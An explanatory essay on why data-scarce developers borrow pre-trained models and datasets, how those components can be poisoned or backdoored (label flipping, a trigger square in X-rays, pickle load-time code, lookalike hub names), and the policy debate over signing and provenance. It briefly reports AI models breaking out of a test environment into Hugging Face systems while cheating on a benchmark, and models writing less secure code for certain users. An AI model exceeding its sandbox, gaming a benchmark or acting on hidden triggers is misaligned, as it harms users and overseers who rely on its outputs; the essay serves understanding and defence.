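# Data scarcity and reliance on untrusted pre-trained models and datasets

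## Borrowed models and data, and how they can be poisoned

Data scarcity means having too few suitable examples, or too few labelled ones, to train an adequate model from scratch. Most organisations that use machine learning are in this position. A few companies can collect billions of images or pages of text and pay for the computing needed to train a model on them. A hospital or a firm of forty people cannot, so it usually starts with a pre-trained model, which its makers have already trained on a large dataset, or a pre-labelled dataset, for which other people have already supplied the answers. Often it knows little about how the model or dataset was made, and somebody may have tampered with it along the way. The US standards institute NIST maintains a vocabulary for attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD,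 it covers both poisoning and supply-chain attacks, which reach the victim through a component from outside.

In a hypothetical example, a small hospital group wants software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist looks at those scans first. Its radiologists have labelled 2,000 scans as "collapsed" or "not collapsed". The group downloads an image model from a model hub, a website where people publish models and datasets (Hugging Face is the largest). It then trains the model further on its own scans and a public dataset of labelled chest X-rays. The group is called a downstream developer because it builds on what others made.

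### What training does

An image model takes the brightness values of a scan's pixels, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a score for each possible answer. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that the layers apply to their inputs. ResNet-50, an older image model that many developers still use, has about 25 million weights.

Training sets those numbers. Software feeds in a scan, compares the resulting scores with the label (the answer a person gave for that scan) and computes a loss $L$, which is large when the model gave a high score to the wrong answer. It then shifts every weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

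$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step over all the examples many times. The rule moves the weights towards whatever label the example has, even if that label is wrong, and it doesn't take into account where the example came from.

2,000 scans are very few for training 25 million weights from random starting values. The model can fit all the scans by relying on accidental details, such as the markings one scanner leaves in the corner of the picture, and then fail on the next patient. To avoid this, somebody first pre-trains the model on a large general collection (for ResNet-50, usually ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories). Its early layers learn to respond to edges, textures and shapes that are often useful for other kinds of picture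 too.

If the hospital found a model that already reads chest X-rays, it could download it and use it unchanged, but every weight would then have been set by strangers. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects built on pre-trained models and found that adapted models were far more common than unchanged ones.

A light change is to replace the last layer, which in ResNet-50 sorts photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The layers below output 2,048 numbers per picture, so a new last layer with two possible answers has 2 × 2,048 + 2 = 4,098 weights. The hospital trains those and freezes the rest. Training so few weights is much more reasonable with 2,000 scans, but it leaves about 99.98% of the finished model identical to the one downloaded from the hub.

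Alternatively, the hospital trains all the layers, usually with a low learning rate to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. Every weight can then change, though most will probably end up close to their starting values. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task, whether it changes only the last layer or all of them. Yasmin and colleagues also found intermediate settings in use, with the lower layers frozen and the upper ones trained. The choice affects safety as well as accuracy, because anything that somebody planted in a frozen layer stays there unchanged.

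### Where an outsider can interfere

An attacker's first opening is the data used to train the pre-trained model. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, and the makers of newer models automatically download far more, sometimes billions of captioned images. Anyone who can put a picture and a caption on a page that the downloading software visits can add to the training set. Doing this to spoil the eventual model is data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. The attacker needs no access to the model's maker and may never have heard of the hospital, but also has little control over the result. The maker may filter out the poisoned pictures, and the effect of any that get through must survive whatever the maker and the hospital do to the model afterwards.

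The public X-ray dataset gives an attacker a more direct route, because it is much smaller and goes straight into the hospital's own training run. The labels are an obvious target. If the dataset holds 10,000 scans, somebody with permission to edit it could change "collapsed" to "not collapsed" on a few hundred, and each changed label would push the model towards missing collapsed lungs. The sure way to detect the changes is to have a radiologist read the scans again, but the hospital took a pre-labelled dataset to avoid paying for that. Honest labelling mistakes affect training in the same way, though they tend to vary in direction, while an attacker's would all push the model towards the same error.

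Somebody who trains and publishes a model is in a stronger position than either of these attackers, because that person controls the examples, the labels and the training itself. Researchers worry most about learned backdoors. A learned backdoor is behaviour stored in a model's weights that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present. BadNets, the 2017 experiment that made the idea widely known, used a sticker on a stop sign as a trigger. For the hospital, the trigger might be a small bright square in one corner of the scan. A model with this backdoor can read ordinary scans as well as a clean model does, but it reports "not collapsed" whenever the square appears. The hospital's accuracy figures won't reveal the problem, since none of its test scans contains the square. Poisoned data can also produce a learned backdoor, and the term applies however the behaviour got into the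 weights.

A model file can carry an attack that doesn't depend on what the model has learned. A download typically bundles the weights with a description of the layers, settings and instructions for preparing the input. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can also hold commands that the computer runs as it opens the file. Hiding malicious code among these commands is called a load-time attack. The model may still read X-rays well, but the hospital loses control of the computer and perhaps of the patient records that computer can access. A scanner that searches files for suspicious commands has a fair chance of catching a load-time attack. Learned backdoors need a different check because they consist of ordinary numbers among millions of others, with no commands for the scanner to detect.

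The hospital's software requests a model from the hub by name, which is the publisher's account followed by the model's title. An outsider can register a name one letter away from a famous one, take over an abandoned account, or break into an active account and replace the files behind a name that people already use. Developers can guard against replaced files by specifying an exact version of the model, but only 12% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied did so. The rest download whatever files are under the name at the time.

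Good provenance would settle many of these doubts, but not all. Provenance is the record of who made a component, what data and parent models they used, and how it was changed. A model or dataset is an untrusted component when the downstream developer cannot verify that record. Most untrusted components are presumably harmless, but the hospital cannot tell which.

### How much borrowing goes on

Several developers may have worked on the hospital's model before the hospital found it on the hub. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) took a snapshot of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and used uploaders' tags to link each model to its declared parents. The links form family trees, some very large.

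One of the smaller trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and holds 147 models over five generations. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's original. Five of these are fine-tuned versions, and the other thirteen are quantizations, copies with the weights rounded so that they take up less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned versions, have descendants of their own, which means that the remaining 128 models in the tree all go back to one or other of those two. Had somebody planted a backdoor in either, it would have had a path into every model below. (Whether it would have survived the journey is another matter.)

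Each time a model is adapted, another person has a chance to change it, but the documentation gets shorter on average. About two thirds of all the models had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes what a model is for and how it was made, and half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models with known relatives nearly always had a card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. The most common dataset name in the models' metadata was "imagefolder", a generic label that Hugging Face's software gives to any folder of pictures a developer loads, which doesn't identify the dataset. The family links also depend on what uploaders declare, so a model whose maker left out the parent looks like an original.

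Image models like the hospital's are a substantial part of this traffic. The most downloaded model in the snapshot was a classifier that flags explicit images.

More recent figures for language models show a steep rise in the use of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download although the training data may be secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to the AI model each customer has picked. It measures this traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 11% of tokens in April, 29% in June and 36% in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives a share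 of 56% for August, up from less than 10% in December 2025. heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the share had passed 70% by October.

These percentages measure volume, which a few heavy users can shift considerably. In June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Open-weight models also account for a smaller share of customers' spending, about a quarter in the October count in Infobae's *Un modelo de IA que no escribe texto* (2026). Vercel's customers are only part of the market, as Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* notes. Figures for earlier months also change between editions, and TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*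 gives 13% for April. Even with these caveats, the open-weight share of volume rose from under 10% to over 70% in ten months.

The gateway figures leave out developers who, like the hospital, download a model and adapt it. At least until July, Vercel counted only four Chinese laboratories that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. A customer who uses a model served this way never handles its files and runs little risk of fetching an impostor with a similar name, but whatever is in the training data and weights can still affect the answers. Large firms adapt downloaded models as well as small ones. AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models, aims for 70% within a year, and fine-tunes them on its own data, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

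A developer with less data gains more from a borrowed component but has less data to check it with. AT&T has plenty of its own data, while the hospital has only 2,000 scans. The hospital may be unable to get its software without a borrowed model, and every scan it keeps back for testing is one fewer for fine-tuning. If it had two million scans, it could train a model from scratch, and borrowing one would only save some time and computing. It could also set aside a hundred thousand scans to test the borrowed model with little loss.

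## Three views of when to use components of unknown origin

People who agree that developers with little data gain the most from borrowed components, and have the least data to check them with, still disagree about what those developers should do. Some favour using the best model available by default, because they consider the gain certain and attacks rare. Others favour reuse after checks, and want publishers to sign and document their models and hubs to scan them, much as the software industry does with ordinary packages. The strictest view is that developers should use only components of known origin wherever a failure could cause serious harm. Hardly anyone holds one of these views in pure form, and some large companies publicly support two of them.

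### Reuse by default

The first argument for simply borrowing a pre-trained model is accuracy. In *How to train your ViT?* (2021), Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues compared training a model from scratch with fine-tuning a free one on two modest collections of images, about 3,000 photographs of pets and about 30,000 satellite images. No amount of training from scratch on the pet photographs came close to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With the satellite images, training from scratch came close but never matched fine-tuning, even with a hundred times as much computing and a long search for good settings. The satellite result is probably more relevant to a hospital, because satellite images, like chest X-rays, look quite unlike most of the photographs in the pre-training collection.

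Steiner and colleagues count pre-training as free for the practitioner because someone else has already done it. They had no reason to account for the risk of tampering, but a defender of reuse does. Perhaps the best defense is that a weaker model also does harm, and does it every day. If the hospital trained its own model on 2,000 scans and that model missed more collapsed lungs, patients would wait longer from the first week. A backdoor harms nobody until an attacker has planted it in a model this hospital happens to use and then got the trigger into a scan.

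Companies that have adopted open-weight models talk more about price and control. Airbnb built a customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap", according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

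Control partly means privacy, because a firm that runs the weights on its own machines sends nothing to the model's maker. This is a serious advantage for a hospital with patient records. Control also means that nobody can take the model away. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep non-Americans off its two most powerful models, and Anthropic took them offline for everybody because screening users was too complicated. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* describes how this pushed customers towards models they could download. One of those customers, Haitham Mengad of the music start-up Stems Labs, sees no risk in the Chinese models and calls fears about them more emotional than rational.

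The privacy argument is valid for data leaks, but it doesn't cover learned backdoors. A learned backdoor needs no connection to whoever planted it, so it works just as well on a hospital computer that is disconnected from the network.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers, argues that open models let a broad community examine their behavior, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It compares this to open-source software, where many readers of the same code have found faults that a single company might have missed or kept quiet about. On this view, a popular model is safer than an obscure one because more people have had the chance to notice something wrong.

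The signatories don't argue against checking. Reuse by default describes what most developers do when nothing stops them, more than a principle they hold. Yasmin and colleagues found that few projects even pin the version of the model they use.

### The dispute of July 2026

Microsoft's letter was part of a public dispute that began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action that included sanctions against Chinese laboratories, which it suspected of improper distillation, meaning training one model on the outputs of another. On 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading American laboratories were both sceptical of open weights.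 David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors.

Microsoft's letter followed on 24 July, with Nvidia, Meta and Palantir among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign. Commercial interest explains some of these decisions, though OpenAI's is harder to explain this way. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it holds.

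Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement that Anthropic published within days. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepts that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, but disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He also thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse models that way. He wants mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country.

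Nearly all of this concerned what a strong model lets its user do to other people. A hospital with an X-ray classifier has to worry instead about what other people may have done to its model, and neither side spent much time on that problem. The signatories did admit that released weights are beyond the original developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. If a popular model turned out to be bad, its maker could not recall the copies and might not be able to find the models that others had built on it.

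That same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Both sides could use the episode as evidence. For the sceptics, it demonstrated what strong models can do. Defenders of open models pointed out that the commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run itself. Axios gives no sign that the intrusion altered any published model, but it showed that the site from which most developers download their components can be broken into.

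### Reuse after checks

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for checks. It begins with an analogy between machine learning and ordinary software. Training data corresponds roughly to the outside packages a program uses, the training code to its source code, the training run to the build that turns source code into something a computer can execute, and the trained model to the finished program.

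The software industry has already faced this problem. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of websites. The industry responded with public logs where a site's owner can spot a certificate that should not exist. Sigstore followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020 and lets programmers sign their code and record the signature in a public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model publishers to do the same. A publisher would sign a fingerprint of the model's files, and anyone who downloads them could confirm that they match what the publisher signed and what everyone else receives.

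They make only modest claims for this approach. They think attacks on model hubs are difficult and perhaps impossible to prevent, because attackers rely on stolen passwords, lookalike names and ordinary malware, which security professionals have fought for decades without defeating. A log makes tampering visible afterwards and shows whose account it came from. It would protect the hospital well against someone who breaks into a publisher's account and swaps the files, provided the publisher watches the log for signatures it didn't make.

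Meiklejohn and colleagues also set out the most reasonable opposing view they know of, which is that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are changing too fast to standardise anything, and any workable solution would add too much overhead. Their answer on overhead is convincing. On a large server, fingerprinting and signing an 8-billion-weight Llama model took about a second and a half, and the 405-billion-weight version took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading the files. To deal with the changing tools, they propose that hubs handle the signing, so that nobody has to alter the underlying software. The urgency of the problem depends on how often attacks happen, and they can only point to individual cases.

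Large companies had been moving in this direction for some time. Google (2023) announced that model makers can and should protect themselves with Sigstore and with SLSA, a framework for recording how a piece of software was built. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) reports that Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer released a common specification for signing models in April 2025. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that Nvidia now signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Google and Nvidia also signed the July letter, which is consistent with their support for signing, since a company can want open models to circulate freely and also want to know who published them.

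Another argument for checks is that better records would save practitioners time even if nobody ever poisoned anything. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners about how they choose models. Ten complained of missing information, such as what data a model had learned from, and nine had found that models did not perform as their publishers claimed. Only three brought up security or privacy. Without reliable information, most interviewees took a high download count as a sign that the community trusted a model. They also commonly picked models from companies like Google and Meta, whose datasets they assumed to be carefully cleaned.

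The main weakness of signing is that few people do it. Jiang and colleagues also measured 63,182 models on Hugging Face in August 2022 and found signed changes in 132 of them, about one in 500. Of 6,243 organisations with accounts there, 199 had verified their identity. The ninth most downloaded model had no model card. These figures are four years old, but Python's main package index had a similar problem. Few programmers uploaded signatures, users could not verify many of them, and the index eventually withdrew the feature. Meiklejohn and colleagues reply that signing should happen by default when a model is uploaded, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

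They also concede a larger point, that a signature alone does not show what a model does or how its maker produced it. An attacker can validly sign a backdoored model under their own name, and an honest laboratory will unknowingly sign a model whose training data someone else poisoned. Even a valid signature covers only one exact set of files, so it no longer applies once someone rounds the weights to save memory.

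Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that the maker publish a short cryptographic summary of the whole training set. The maker could later prove whether a particular item was included without revealing the rest. If radiologists discovered a batch of falsified X-rays, the hospital could ask whether its model had been trained on them. But the basic scheme doesn't force a dishonest maker to summarise the data it actually used, and methods that would do so did not scale to large models when the paper appeared. The paper ends by warning against a box-ticking exercise that gives a false sense of transparency.

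The analogy with software also raises doubts about the argument that many people look for faults in open models. Programmers can read open-source code because its authors publish the source. Most makers of open-weight models publish the weights, which correspond to the finished program, but withhold ingredients such as the training data. Many outsiders can still test such a model, which has some value, but they have to do so without seeing what went into it.

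### Known origin where a failure matters

Anyone who takes these concessions seriously has a reason to go further. If neither ordinary tests nor the weights reveal a learned backdoor, the remaining evidence is how the model's maker trained it and on what data.

Makers of fully open models supply that evidence. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo language models along with their training data and code. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre did the same with their Apertus models in 2025. Outsiders can search the data for signs of poisoning, and with enough money they could repeat the training and compare the results. Both projects present their openness mainly as a benefit to research and public accountability, so the security argument is largely left for others to make.

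ResNet-50's usual training photographs are public and its training recipe is well known, but the hospital can't tell whether the file it downloads was actually trained that way. A signature from a maker it trusts would help it find out. Requiring a known origin therefore depends on the tools of the checks camp.

Relying on public data and familiar makers also has limits. Public data can contain poison that nobody has noticed, particularly when the collection is too large for anyone to read. A familiar maker can have a disloyal employee. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had dismissed an intern for interfering with a training run.

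Public bodies tend to use a cruder test, the maker's country. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove everything made by DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, and to buy nothing more from it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June, and Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* dates it to 26 July. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. Belgium, Italy and Taiwan also forbid officials to use DeepSeek, and Canada, India and the Netherlands are among the countries that restrict it.

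In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that goes further. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They expect models to be a worse problem because a radio stays on its mast, whereas a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

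Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and the sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Airbnb could still keep its customer-service agent, so the proposal does follow the principle of being strict where failure matters most.

The House Homeland Security Committee concedes that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. The Homeland Security order contains a smaller concession, allowing an agency to ask for an exception if it has a compelling justification, such as being unable to carry out a critical function without the model.

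### Poisoning and the supplier's country

Fear of a hidden backdoor and distrust of a foreign supplier are often mentioned together, but they call for different remedies. Most of the reasons behind the DeepSeek order concern data. The company's servers are in China, Chinese law lets the authorities obtain what is on them, and officials who use the service may disclose sensitive information in their questions. These are good reasons to avoid DeepSeek's website, but they hardly apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. The order also alleges that the models may contain malware and other vulnerabilities, a concern that would remain if the agency ran them locally.

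The House report also cites economic dependence, state subsidy and the alleged copying of American models. These concerns may justify a trade policy, but they have no bearing on whether a set of weights contains a trigger. The language about hidden behaviour has become more careful over time. In April John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, told Jones that the Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Seven months later the committees formally found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

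In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton gave programming tasks to four Chinese models and one American one, and varied who seemed to be asking. Three of the Chinese models wrote less secure code for a user who appeared to work for the US government, which resembles how a model with a hidden trigger would behave. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder did worst, with about 130% more vulnerabilities than for a neutral user. But the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot and accepts that they don't show backdoors or deliberate insertion. The firm still recommends that the government block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and critical infrastructure.

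A component's country of origin is at best a rough guide to the risk of poisoning. It indicates who might have a motive and who could pressure the maker, so a government that expects to be a target can reasonably give it weight. It is less useful to a hospital. An American laboratory that collects captions from the open web is exposed to anyone in the world who can edit a web page, and someone who uploads a lookalike model can claim any nationality. Judging components by country also gives different results in different countries. China requires official approval for every generative AI service offered to its public, and no leading American model has it.

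### The facts on which the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a missed diagnosis against a cheaper product, but much of it depends on measurable facts.

1. How much does borrowing save a developer with a few thousand examples? Reuse by default depends on the answer being "a great deal". If the hospital could get nearly as far alone, even a small risk would be hard to justify.

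2. How much poisoned data does an attacker need? If it takes a fixed percentage of the training set, the largest collections are fairly safe because few attackers could supply enough. If a few hundred examples will do at any size, then a big, well-known maker is no great protection.

3. Does fine-tuning on one's own data remove a backdoor? If it reliably did, the hospital would clean its model in the course of ordinary work, and much of the case for stricter rules would fall away.

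4. Can a developer with little data detect a bad component? This divides the checks camp from those who insist on known origin. Signing and scanning do not reach learned backdoors, and a test that does may need more data than the hospital has.

5. How often do attackers tamper with shared models and datasets? Mengad sees no risk and Moolenaar sees hidden vulnerabilities, and neither offers a count.

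6. Who bears the loss? A developer who pockets the savings while patients or customers carry the risk will choose reuse more readily than one who pays for both.

7. What do safer sources cost, in money and in accuracy? The House committees' own finding suggests that for language models the price is high. It may be much lower for an image classifier of the hospital's kind, where older models with public training data still do useful work.

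## How much data and money reuse saves

Reusing a pre-trained model can save the hospital the cost of labelling more scans and running a long training job. Computing has a market price, so the saving on training is fairly easy to estimate. The saving on labelling is harder to estimate because it depends on how many more scans the hospital would have needed to train an equally good model from random weights.

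### A formula for the data saved

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this for language models that learn to write Python, a programming language. Some of their models started from random weights and saw only Python. Others first learned from 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch, and subtracted the Python that the pre-trained model had seen. The remainder is the amount of Python that pre-training replaced. They call it the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that a short formula predicts it:

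$$D_T = k \, D_F^{\,\alpha} \, N^{\,\beta}$$

Here $D_F$ is the developer's own data, in characters, and $N$ is roughly the number of weights. The constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pre-training and fine-tuning data. For a model pre-trained on text and fine-tuned on Python, $k$ = 19,000, $\alpha$ = 0.18 and $\beta$ = 0.38.

Suppose a developer has 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, and a pre-trained model with 40 million weights:

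$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times 300{,}000^{0.18} \times 40{,}000{,}000^{0.38} \approx 142 \text{ million}$$

Pre-training has replaced 142 million characters, about 470 times what the developer owns. The curve that Hernandez and colleagues plot for this case gives a figure nearer 1,000 times, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. If the developer had 3 million characters, the amount replaced ($D_T$) would rise only to about 215 million, and the multiple would fall to 72. This is why developers with the least data are said to gain the most from reusing pre-trained models.

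Under the formula, pre-training also saves more data for larger models. Ten times as many weights multiply $D_T$ by 2.4, about the same increase as if the developer had a hundred times as much data. But a model trained from scratch on a small dataset stops improving once it reaches a certain size. The saving also depends on the pre-training data. When half of it was code in other programming languages, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. The developer with 300,000 characters would then save about 545 million characters, nearly four times as many as before.

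The formula can't reliably predict the result for 2,000 scans. All of these findings come from a single target, Python, and the models learned by predicting text, without labels, whereas the hospital's model learns from a radiologist's answers. The formula also holds only in what Hernandez and colleagues call the low-data regime, where a developer has at most a tenth of the data needed to reach 99% of the performance possible with unlimited data. And they used training settings chosen for learning ordinary text from scratch, which may have distorted the results on the smallest datasets.

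### The same measurement in other fields

Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the hospital's problem, using heart traces. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, they pre-trained models on 2.3 million labelled recordings, fine-tuned them on six other tasks and fitted a formula of the same form. Fine-tuning saved data on all six, but the exponents were very different from those for Python. On three tasks that were close to the pre-training, the exponent on the developer's own data was between 1.78 and 2.59. Any value above 1 means that the multiple grows as the developer collects more data, at least over the range tested. For detecting structural heart disease, a more distant task, the exponent was only 0.42. Hernandez and colleagues had interpreted a small exponent as a sign that two tasks are close, but here the more distant task had the smaller exponent.

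The effect of model size also changed direction between fields. Smaller pre-trained models for heart traces gave larger relative savings. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) compared twelve model sizes and found that the best pre-training mixture helped larger models more. For radiotherapy scans, *Impact of Pretraining Length, Model Size, and Annotation Budget* (2026) found that the effect of longer pre-training depended on model size. Savings seem to carry over from field to field, but how large they are has to be measured each time.

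The savings are sometimes very large. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes models that predict the energy of arrangements of atoms. A model first trained on less accurate calculations, which require less computing, did better with 1,000 accurate examples than a model trained from scratch did with more than 10,000. If the trends continued in straight lines, the advantage would disappear at about 720,000 examples for energies and 317,000 for forces. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a model trained on other annotation tasks reached 77.7% accuracy on a new one after fine-tuning. The same model trained from scratch scored zero, however long the training lasted.

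A developer who could afford either more pre-training or more data of its own would want to know which to buy. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed this with a different formula. Barnett took a language model with 2.8 billion weights at 15 stages of its pre-training, fine-tuned it 750 times on small samples from five datasets, and fitted the resulting loss $L$ to

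$$L = (A \, p^{-a} + G) \, f^{-b} + E$$

where $p$ is the number of pre-training steps and $f$ the number of fine-tuning examples. $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. As pre-training continues, the term $A \, p^{-a}$ shrinks towards zero and leaves $G$, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. Only the developer's own data can reduce what remains.

The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. With unlimited pre-training, going from 100 to 1,000 examples would lower the loss by about 0.36 on the encyclopedia and by less than 0.02 on the mathematics papers. So a developer can manage with very little data if it resembles what the model has already seen, but has to collect more if it is unfamiliar, no matter how good the pre-trained model is.

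The gap for the house cat genome was only 0.55, although DNA looks nothing like text. Barnett attributes this to the sequence having little structure for a model to learn, so a small gap can also mean that there is little to gain. Barnett tested only one model size, and four of the five datasets were text.

### Medical images

The best-known doubts about reuse come from medical imaging. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 200,000 photographs of the retina, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. They measured each network's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. ResNet-50 reached 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights, and smaller networks gained nothing from ImageNet weights. On a similar number of chest X-rays, ImageNet weights helped with some conditions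 and hurt with others.

They then repeated the retina experiment with 5,000 images, which is closer to what the hospital has. Pre-training now helped ResNet-50 more, raising it from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a simpler network about a third of its size reached 93.6% from random weights. A hospital without a pre-trained model could choose that simpler network, so the real benefit of pre-training was one percentage point rather than 2.4. The formula for $D_T$ also compares models of equal size, so it may exaggerate what a developer saves.

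Longer training can also remove much of the advantage of pre-training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained networks to find objects in everyday photographs and gave those that started from random weights enough time to catch up. The table shows average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects in the right places.

| Training images | From random weights | From ImageNet weights |
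|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 or more images, pre-trained weights saved only training time. At 10,000, the network with random weights needed 220,000 training steps and the pre-trained one needed 60,000. Training from scratch began to fail somewhere between 10,000 and 3,500 images. With 1,000 images, a search for better settings raised the score of the network trained from scratch to only 5.4.

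These photographs contain about seven labelled objects each, so 10,000 of them hold far more information than 10,000 X-rays with one label apiece. On another collection of 15,000 photographs with 2.3 objects each, the pre-trained network still scored clearly higher, 82.7 to 77.6. Steiner and colleagues found a similar pattern with their pet and satellite pictures.

The early sceptics were right about large datasets, but the hospital has only 2,000 scans. That is below the size at which He and colleagues saw training from scratch fail, and below the 5,000 images at which Raghu and colleagues still found a modest gain from pre-training.

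Pre-training has also improved since those experiments. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) tested models pre-trained on up to 300 million photographs, more than 200 times as many as in ImageNet. The best model beat an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions. The larger models could match the ordinary one with 30% to 60% of the training data. The ordinary model was also pre-trained, so these figures measure only the added benefit of using a better pre-trained model.

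The 300 million photographs belong to a private Google collection, so outsiders cannot inspect them. However, models pre-trained on a public collection of 14 million did almost as well on the medical tasks. A hospital that insisted on public pre-training data would have lost little performance in this case.

The benefit also depends on what the hospital wants to predict. Li and colleagues compared published heart-trace models on six benchmarks. The best pre-trained model averaged an AUC of 0.882, against 0.812 for the best model trained from scratch. On standard diagnoses from a well-known German collection, the lead was only 0.925 to 0.919, over a network trained from scratch with fewer than half a million weights. For predicting a patient's death, the lead was larger, 0.863 to 0.773.

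Very large general models have further reduced the number of examples needed. *Leveraging Image Editing Foundation Models for Data-Efficient CT Metal Artifact Reduction* (2026) adapted an image-editing model to remove the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans. With only 16 pairs of example images, the adapted model beat three specialist models on one measure of image quality, although the specialists had learned from vastly more data. Most of the further improvement came by the time the model had 64 pairs.

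The benefit also depends on how the hospital fine-tunes the model. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that, when data is scarce, training all the weights can overfit and may do worse than training only the last layer, which leaves nearly all of the borrowed weights unchanged.

### Languages with little text

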